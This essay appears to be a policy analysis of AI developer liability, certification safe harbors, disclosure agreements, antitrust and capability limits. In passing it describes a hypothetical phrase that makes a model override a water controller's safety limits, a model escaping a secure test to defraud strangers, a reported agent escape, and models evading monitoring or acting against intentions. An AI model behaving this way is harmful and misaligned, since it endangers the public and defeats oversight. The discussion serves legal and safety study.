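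In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the SEC and *The Wall Street Journal* internal research on how the company's products affected users, including teenage girls on Instagram. State attorneys general announced an investigation that November and sued Meta in 2023. The resulting settlement could cost the company up to $18 billion, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*.

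The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when those penalties exceed $1 million. It also forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting, and in July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had done this.

An employee's legal protection depends on what they report. Federal law protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities fraud, and the False Claims Act protects people who report fraud on the government. An employee who reports only that the company ignored a sentence on its website may not be reporting a violation of any law, and the company might be free to fire them. If the same sentence is in a prospectus or a federal contract, the employee has a much better claim to protection.

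## Should disclosure or an outside audit shield a developer from lawsuits?

Letting outsiders examine a model costs money and can produce evidence against the developer. Several proposals would offer developers protection from lawsuits in return, which lawyers call a safe harbor. None of the four main proposals has become law with its protection intact. California came closest, but the law it enacted in September 2026 only lets a court consider an audit. Vaccine makers have such protection, but the government approves each vaccine and a public fund pays people who are hurt. The four AI proposals included neither safeguard.

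### Four kinds of protection

Suppose that in March a certifier approves the developer's model from the water case. In May an engineer discovers that a certain phrase makes the model ignore its rule against overriding a controller's safety limits. A manager reads the engineer's memo and does nothing. In July the intruder uses the phrase, and the poisoned resident suffers $2 million in losses. Assume a jury that read the memo would hold the developer liable for the full amount.

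| Protection | Effect of the certificate | What the resident collects from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of compliance | The jury weighs it against the memo | $2 million |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes the developer was careful until the resident produces evidence that it wasn't | $2 million, if the resident obtains the memo |
| Damages cap of $500,000 | It limits the award | $500,000 |
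| Full immunity | It ends the case | Nothing, unless an exception applies |

A presumption of care has a limited effect on a negligence claim, because the claimant has to prove carelessness anyway. It matters more if the resident never obtains the memo. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, a jury could then infer carelessness from the model's behavior alone, but the presumption might cancel that inference. The presumption would be irrelevant to a strict product liability claim, because the resident wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

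The effect of full immunity depends heavily on its exceptions. Most proposals withdraw protection from a developer that was reckless, meaning it knew of a serious danger and ignored it. The manager who ignored the memo was arguably reckless. But if nobody at the company had looked for such phrases, the developer would probably have been only negligent and kept its immunity. An exception for recklessness alone therefore gives a developer another reason not to investigate.

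### What each proposal offered

| Proposal | What the developer must do | Claims it avoids | Conduct that loses protection | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's scheme (2025) | Get certified by a licensed private body and pass annual audits | Tort claims over other people's misuse of its models | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Remains a proposal |
| California SB 813, March 2025 version | Get the model certified by a private body that the Attorney General has designated | Injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct | Became law in 2026 without the protection |
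| RISE Act (2025) | Publish details of the model and explain its limits to professionals | Errors made while a licensed professional uses the model for a client | Recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud | No action since its introduction |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol until release | Certain catastrophes | Recklessness or intent | Returned to committee in May 2026 |

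In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes a government commission that would license several competing certifiers. Each certifier would write its own safety and security standards, and developers could choose whether to join and which certifier to use. A certified developer could still face suits under civil rights or consumer protection law.

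A certified developer could also face suits over its own use of a model. Before the Hugging Face break-in, Ball gave the example of a model that escapes from a secure test and defrauds strangers, and he thinks OpenAI should probably be liable for that. So Hugging Face could sue OpenAI even if OpenAI were certified, but the poisoned resident would have to prove something worse than ordinary carelessness to sue a certified developer. The resident could still sue the software company, which might have to pay the developer's share as well as its own in a state with full joint and several liability.

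Ball also suggests weaker versions. The immunity could stop at a certain amount of harm, such as $500 million of property damage, and a presumption of care could apply above it. He notes that someone neutral would then have to estimate the damage before any trial. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organization that promotes this kind of private oversight, when he wrote the proposal. In June 2026 OpenAI hired him as head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*

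Fathom sponsored California's SB 813 and told legislators that it was one of a handful of organizations qualified to become a certifier. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) says the March 2025 version would have protected deployers and users as well as developers. The committee imagined a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

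The bill also gave the Attorney General little control. He had to designate at least one certifier and could not modify an applicant's plan, and applicants would have audited their own independence from the industry. After the committee objected, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption of due care. A claimant could have overcome this presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The bill became law without the immunity or the presumption.

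Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), and it doesn't require any developer to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." A developer could use a favorable audit to show that it took care. But if the audit had warned about the phrase that the intruder used, the resident could try to use the audit against the developer.

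Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in June 2025. It covers professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers who use AI while serving clients. The bill would require more disclosure than SB 53 in one respect, because a developer would have to publish the hidden instructions its model receives, any guiding document it used in training, and the guidance it gave to people who rated the model's answers. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

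The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new way the model can fail. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its protection only for later harm that the delay caused.

Suppose a doctor relies on a model's mistaken advice about a dose. The injured patient can sue the doctor, who is probably insured. But if the doctor had good reason to trust the model, the patient might lose that case and, under the bill, be unable to sue the developer. The bill would not affect the water case, because the intruder was not a professional serving a client. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors for the bill.

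Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from lawsuits only over harm that reached 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. If a model helped someone release a nerve agent, the victims' families could sue the developer for negligence if it killed 99 people and injured nobody else, but not if it killed 100. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would do nearly the opposite, making developers pay without proof of fault once the harm is large enough.

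The conditions were easy to meet because no outsider had to check the developer's work, and the developer had to follow its protocol only until it released the model. A developer that ignored a warning two months after release would therefore have kept its protection unless a claimant could prove recklessness. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.

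Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, quotes Weil calling the bill's approach "pretty indefensible." Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable regardless of their state of mind. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card."

OpenAI testified for Illinois's SB 3444 in April 2026, warning of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements," as Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports. In May it told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's liability safe harbor and had been silent about it. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier support, since the safe harbor was the bill's central provision and the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI," according to Transformer's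 *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* OpenAI instead endorsed SB 315, which requires audits and gives developers no immunity. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records.

### The case for the exchange

Ball argues that courts are poorly suited to policing the misuse of a technology with countless uses. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company for carrying the call, and he thinks AI developers should have similar protection. He also imagines humans with the minds of apes finding a spring whose water gives them full intelligence. In his view, nobody would sell the water if the seller were liable for everything people later did with their intelligence.

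The analogies are weaker as arguments against negligence liability than against strict liability, because a careful water seller would owe nothing under negligence. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also refuse a dangerous request, whereas a phone company normally doesn't monitor what callers say. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country.

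Ball has a better argument about uncertainty. Because few cases reach trial, developers may wait years to learn what the law requires, and then learn it from jurors with no expertise in AI. Claimants also tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus and harmed someone, he expects that Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its part in the harm. Certifiers could set standards in advance and revise them faster than a legislature could. They could also specialize, for instance in models that anyone can download.

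Protection from lawsuits would also give developers a reason to join, but only if it was generous. Suppose certification costs $30 million a year and a developer expects to pay $100 million a year in damages. Full immunity would leave the developer $70 million a year better off. A presumption that reduces damages by a tenth would save only $10 million, so the developer would stay out unless its customers valued the certificate. Ball accepts that some developers would decline to join if they got only a presumption. The protection most likely to attract developers is therefore the one that leaves victims with the least compensation.

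Immunity could also appeal most to careless developers. If qualifying cost $30 million, a careful company that expected to pay $20 million in damages would not apply, but a careless one that expected to pay $200 million would. The scheme would then protect the companies that most need the threat of a lawsuit, unless certifiers were strict enough to turn them away.

A legislature can avoid this problem by requiring audits, as Illinois has done. A coalition of California advocacy groups that opposed SB 813 in 2025 also preferred requirements to a system that offers developers legal protection in exchange for audits. It wanted lawmakers to regulate AI developers like the makers of other potentially harmful products.

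### The certificate as a ceiling

Suppose fixing the flaw described in the May memo would cost the developer $5 million and prevent $40 million in expected damage. A developer with full immunity would owe no damages if it left the flaw in place, though it might still fix the flaw to protect its reputation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that immunity would encourage a "check-the-box" approach, in which companies do what certification requires and then stop looking for new dangers.

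The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent injured people, argued that a good standard doesn't need immunity, because a company that meets the standard can already cite that as evidence of reasonable care. If the standard is poor, a jury can say so, but immunity would prevent the jury from deciding that.

Competition among certifiers could lower standards, because a developer can choose the least demanding one. In a 2013 study of 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, Victor Bennett and colleagues found that garages with more local competitors passed a larger share of cars. Drivers who failed a test were also less likely to return to the same garage. A certifier would have more to lose by failing a frontier developer than a garage has by failing a driver, because the developer would be a far more valuable customer.

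Under Ball's proposal, if a certifier negligently approved a developer whose model then caused a major harm, the commission could revoke the certifier's license, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. This would give developers a reason to avoid lenient certifiers. But if one certifier served three of the five leading developers, officials might hesitate to revoke its license over one company's failure, since all three would then be exposed to lawsuits. Ball also doesn't specify whether people harmed before the revocation could sue.

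### What happened with vaccines

In the 1980s, lawsuits led several companies to stop making childhood vaccines. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. A person who believes a covered vaccine hurt them must first bring a claim against the government, and doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, the government presumes that the vaccine caused it. This presumption favors the injured person, whereas the one in SB 813 would have favored the developer.

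A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for every disease the dose prevents, pays for the awards. A claimant who is unhappy with the result can reject it and sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that claimants can't argue the vaccine's design was defective.

By 2025 the program had paid more than $5 billion and granted nearly half of the claims it had decided. Ball cites estimates that 85% of the program's money reaches victims, compared with about half in tort cases, where the rest goes to lawyers and administration. Vaccine supply and research also seem to have benefited, according to work Ramakrishnan cites.

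The program has serious weaknesses. Many claims have taken years, and Congress has never raised the original $250,000 limit on payments for pain and suffering. People injured by Covid-19 vaccines have had to use a separate program, which also covers Covid-19 drugs and devices. It has a higher standard of proof and pays nothing for pain and suffering. By 2025 it had received more than 13,000 Covid-19 claims, and fewer than 100 had led to payment. Manufacturers had broad immunity under both programs, so the difference for victims came mostly from the compensation rules.

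The conditions for AI are less favorable. The Food and Drug Administration licenses each vaccine before sale, and a manufacturer can't switch to a more lenient regulator. Doctors can list many of the injuries a vaccine may cause, but nobody could do the same for a frontier model. A single AI catastrophe could also exhaust a fund built from small, predictable taxes.

SB 813's original immunity looked more like the rule for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a catheter burst during a heart procedure, and the Supreme Court barred the patient's main claims because federal regulators had approved the device. No special fund compensated him. SB 813 would have gone further by giving a private certifier's decision a similar effect.

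### Which objections a better design could answer

Changing who pays the certifier could reduce the pressure to be lenient. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Anthropic proposed pooled funding for AI evaluators in June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). SB 813 lets the audited company pay its IVO, but forbids payment that depends on the result.

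To keep developers from doing only what the certificate requires, a legislature could limit protection to dangers that the certifier examined, and end it when the developer learns something important and doesn't report it. In the water case, the developer would have lost its protection soon after the May memo unless it told the certifier. The RISE Act's 30-day rule is similar, but a developer should lose protection for concealing a danger even when the victim can't prove that the delay caused the injury. The threat of losing protection would encourage developers to report the dangers they find, but it wouldn't make them look for any, so the certifier would have to run its own tests.

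Compensation is harder to secure. A legislature could require a fund or insurance to pay anyone who loses the right to sue. That would work for the resident's $2 million but not for a $100 billion disaster, because insurers limit how much they will cover. The requirement would also make the exchange more expensive for developers, who could then decide not to join.

No design can make up for the lack of reliable standards. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, opposing a related bill, described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent." They were arguing against new rules for their members, but their point counts at least as strongly against immunity based on those audits. The software trade group BSA warned that SB 813 could favor particular testing methods before they had matured. A jury can give little weight to a weak audit if it is only evidence,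 but if the audit confers immunity, a court has to dismiss the resident's claim even when other experts have since shown the auditor's test to be useless.

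## Why do competing developers hesitate to accept these arrangements?

Openness puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage when its competitors disclose nothing. A binding agreement could remove that disadvantage, but only if each developer can tell whether the others are complying. Developers also raise objections based on antitrust law, free speech, secrecy and the risk of lawsuits. Most of these objections are stronger against an agreement to slow down development than against an agreement to publish test results.

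### Why withholding pays

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to publish their tests for dangerous capabilities. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means a better outcome for that developer.

| | B discloses | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 3 for each | 0 for A, 4 for B |
| **A withholds** | 4 for A, 0 for B | 2 for each |

Suppose two competing developers, A and B, each choose whether to disclose information or withhold it. If B discloses, A gets 3 by disclosing and 4 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 0 by disclosing and 2 by withholding. A does better by withholding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore withhold and get 2, although each would get 3 if both disclosed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

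A developer that discloses information alone shows rivals how far its research has advanced, may frighten customers and gives evidence to people who sue it. Slowing down alone hurts it even more. In an essay of September 6, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab could responsibly keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer." OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Investors also dislike the idea of slowing down. AI-related stocks fell worldwide on September 14 after leaders of several large AI companies called for a slower pace, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

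A conditional commitment changes the game by requiring both developers to disclose once both have signed, and requiring nothing of either until then. If only A signs, it can keep withholding and still get 2, and if both sign, each gets 3. Signing can therefore only help each developer.

This works only if the developers can detect a breach. After both have signed, A could get 4 by secretly leaving out its worst results, which is 1 point more than it would get by complying. As with a bond, a penalty of 2 deters A only if outsiders would catch a breach more than half the time. If they would never catch one, no penalty would deter it. B would then expect A to cheat and would withhold as well, so both would get 2 again.

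Developers also face each other again at every release. If B responds to a breach by withholding from then on, A gains 1 point from the breach and loses 1 point at each later release. The breach then leaves A better off only if A values each release less than half as much as the one before. A developer might value later releases so little if it expected the next model to determine who wins the race.

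If a contract among more than two developers requires everyone's signature, any one of them can block it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, avoided this problem by taking effect once at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals had ratified it. An AI agreement could similarly take effect once, say, four of the five leading developers had signed.

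Real developers sometimes disclose without any contract. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing his company's figures. The exchange suggests that a developer's payoff from disclosing alone can be higher than the 0 in the table, particularly if it expects a rival to follow, but one exchange can't show that disclosure will last.

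### Antitrust law

American antitrust law bans agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who win a suit can collect three times their losses. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

| Agreement among developers | Antitrust risk |
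|---|---|
| Charge the same prices or divide up customers | Almost always illegal |
| Delay models or cap their capabilities | High, because customers get less |
| Privately exchange planned prices or release dates | High, because it helps rivals avoid competing |
| Share warnings about attacks and ways to block them | Usually low |
| Publish test results in a common format | Usually low, because customers can use the information too |

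An agreement to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety.

In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed in public to "pace the frontier," according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The alleged harm was to paid subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The companies could argue that each decided independently, but the Supreme Court held in *Interstate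 Circuit v. United States* (1939) that competitors can form an illegal agreement by knowingly accepting the same invitation, even if they never discuss it with one another.

A developer has more reason to sign a commitment that binds it only if its rivals act too, but signing also documents the agreement that an antitrust claimant would otherwise have to prove. The risk is small if the developers promise only to publish information, and larger if they promise to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, because waiting delays competition.

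Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Some senators were more sympathetic and had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, while Congress was still negotiating it (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

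The critics have a fair point, because an exemption broad enough to cover a slowdown could also protect leading companies that wanted to delay a cheaper rival product. Most experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Justice Department can tell companies, in a business review letter, whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. One expert wanted prompt replies to requests for these letters, and another wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

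Developers have had less antitrust guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The agencies said in a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. By analogy, a developer should be able to warn its rivals about a new way to defeat models' safeguards, provided it leaves out prices and product plans.

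The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers another partial answer by limiting antitrust damages to actual losses, instead of triple losses, for companies that notify the government of a joint research venture. Developers could use it to design safety tests together. A statute requiring every developer to disclose would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying a law, not an agreement with their rivals. Senators considered a uniform rule of this kind in their September negotiations over a duty of care, though it would also have blocked some state laws.

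### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that force companies to speak as well as laws that silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no fee" to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. Under that decision, a state can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and isn't too burdensome. Courts are much more skeptical of laws that make companies express opinions on contested subjects.

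A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, and the state agreed in 2025 not to enforce it. In November 2025, the same court temporarily blocked a California law requiring companies to report the financial risks they face from climate change, but not one requiring them to report their emissions. The court gave no reasons, but the difference may be that companies can measure their emissions, whereas reporting on future risk requires more judgment.

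Frontier AI laws require developers to disclose both facts and judgments. The number of simulated attacks a model completed is a fact, but a developer explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk must take a position on a disputed subject. Statutes like California's SB 53 let developers choose that position by writing their own safety frameworks. A developer could challenge such a statute by comparing it to the social media law, and the state could answer that it is regulating information about a product's safety, not editorial decisions about other people's speech.

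xAI has tested a similar argument against another California statute, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data used to train their models. It sued in December 2025, claiming that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued.

Legislatures can reduce the risk of a First Amendment challenge by asking a developer which tests it ran and what the results were, instead of asking for its opinion of the danger. A voluntary agreement carries even less risk. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), newspapers named a source after promising him anonymity, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing over the broken promise. The newspapers had promised to withhold information, but a developer that promised to publish it would also have accepted the duty voluntarily.

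### Trade secrets and attackers

Publishing a trade secret can destroy its value because the law protects it only while its owner keeps it secret. In *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, objected to making developers justify their redactions and preferred that they not have to disclose any trade secrets or security information at all. That would protect secrets more simply, but readers could not tell whether a report had omitted its most important finding.

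The security objection is stronger because attackers can read a public report too. Suppose the developer in the water case finds that its model completes seven of ten simulated attacks on pump controllers. The town's utility could take precautions after seeing that figure, and the poisoned resident could use it as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. An intruder would learn from it only that the model was worth trying. The prompts used in the successful attacks would be far more useful to an intruder, and the resident could get them later under a court order. The developer can therefore publish the figure and send the prompts confidentially to officials and an outside evaluator.

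Computer security researchers deal with the same conflict by telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing it later. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix the flaw. A delay works less well for AI models. Developers may block one harmful prompt without stopping similar ones, and instructions for making a dangerous pathogen would remain dangerous after 90 days. For such information, an agreement would need permanent confidentiality and an outsider to check what the developer had withheld.

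### Do lawsuits stop people from reporting mistakes?

Ramakrishnan argues that fear of liability gives developers a reason not to look for dangers. Doctors and pilots have faced a similar problem for decades, and the evidence from medicine is mixed.

Gallagher and colleagues surveyed more than 2,600 doctors in the United States and Canada for a study published in 2006. Doctors in the two countries had similar attitudes and experiences with telling patients about errors, even though Canada's malpractice system is milder. A 2012 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered in their care. Staff had not thought of 61% of the harmful events as something to report. Better definitions and training could get many of those events reported without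 changing anyone's legal exposure.

Openness may reduce lawsuits. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims afterward fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in the state. The result also doesn't transfer easily to a catastrophe, since a hospital can afford to compensate one patient at a time.

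Aviation offers more direct evidence that people report more when they trust the recipient. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a program in 1975 for pilots to report safety problems, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA took over the reports the next year. It removes names from the reports before sharing them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The program has since collected about two million reports. It does not cover crimes or accidents, and it does not protect pilots from lawsuits by injured passengers.

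The rules for crashes are closer to what would be needed for AI incidents. Federal law bars anyone suing for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence. Victims can still use the facts investigators collected and ask a court to order the airline to produce its records. Congress took a similar approach for hospitals in 2005, when it made certain reports to patient safety organizations privileged, so claimants generally can't obtain them, but ordinary medical records remain available.

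A privilege for AI incidents could follow the same rule. In the version of the water case where an engineer wrote a memo about the flaw in May, the developer could send an incident center a frank analysis after the poisoning, and the resident could not use that analysis in court. The resident could still use the engineer's memo and the model's logs. If the privilege covered everything a developer sent to the center, the developer could keep the memo out of court by attaching it to the analysis.

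Such a privilege would probably increase reporting among employees and companies that already want to share what they know. It would do less to change a developer's decision to skip a test, because the test results themselves would still be evidence. A pilot reports a mistake that has already happened, whereas a developer may be deciding whether to create the evidence.

### The dispute over capability limits

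The late-2026 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows how hard it is to write an agreement that rivals can check. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost." Shared limits would keep a company from bearing that disadvantage alone.

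In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They did suggest a yardstick, perplexity, which a developer calculates like this:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

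N is the number of words (or pieces of words) in a sample of text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity for the pair is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The logarithm of perplexity is called pretraining loss, after the stage of training in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

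Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and described loss as an excellent research tool, but found three problems with using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details:

- **It misses later training.** After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good work on tasks such as coding. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
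- **It is easy to game.** A developer could change how it trains a model so that its loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost.
- **It could redirect research.** Developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

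The possibility of gaming damages an agreement most, because in the two-developer game a commitment fails when nobody can see a breach. A developer can also change its perplexity by choosing harder text, so an independent evaluator would at least have to pick the text and run the calculation. That would not solve the problem of later training. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around ever-larger pretraining could miss gains from other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

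Besides loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but each requires a different kind of access. An outsider can test a finished model's capability by using it, whereas METR needed internal company data to estimate how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research.

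In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. Because a company could relabel that work as safety research or product development, they would count doubtful cases toward the limit. They note that the simplest rule would be to count all of a company's work. That rule would be hard to evade, but it would also restrict the real safety research that their narrower definition is meant to protect.

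Developers can publish several measures now, as OpenAI and Anthropic have started to do with loss, without first resolving any of these disputes. They can decide later whether any of the measures is reliable enough to use as a limit.

### Developers outside the agreement

A developer that doesn't sign can read what the signatories publish and keep selling while they wait. Whether this ruins the agreement depends on how much business the signatories lose. In the two-developer game, each developer gets 3 points if both disclose and 2 if both withhold. If losing business to an outsider lowers the 3 points to 2.5, the signatories still benefit from the agreement, but if it lowers them to 1.5, they would be better off without it. Publishing a test result probably loses a developer few customers, but a six-month pause could lose it many, so an agreement to publish can survive with more outsiders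 than an agreement to pause.

Some developers outside these arrangements are American. CCIA, a trade group, complains that the state laws concentrate on large developers although small ones could build models with similar risks. Chinese companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download, raise a harder problem. Some have made voluntary pledges. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, but they were among 17 companies that made separate safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024. A developer can release a model's weights without disclosing what dangers it found, although others can run their own tests on the model.

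These developers are harder to hold liable. If the software company in the water case had built its assistant on a Chinese open-weight model, the resident might win a judgment against the model's developer in an American court but struggle to collect it if the developer had no American assets. The resident could still sue the software company. In Texas, for example, a seller that did not make a defective product is usually protected from product liability claims, but it loses that protection if the court has no jurisdiction over the manufacturer. If courts treated models as products, a rule like this would give American businesses a reason to ask foreign developers for test results before building on their models. Such a rule would not help if the intruder had downloaded the model himself.

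Governments could add pressure by requiring developers from any country to make disclosures before selling to public agencies. The Montreal Protocol worked partly because its members restricted trade in the regulated chemicals with countries that had not joined. A model is much easier to move across a border than a shipment of chemicals, so trade restrictions would affect businesses more than criminals. A slowdown would probably also need the Chinese government's cooperation. Constantin reports that Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

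Signatories will want to stop delaying their own releases if a developer outside the agreement overtakes them. The agreement could allow this when an independent evaluator finds that an outsider's model has passed a stated level of capability. Signatories should still have to publish their test results, because a rival's progress doesn't justify withholding from the public what their own models can do.
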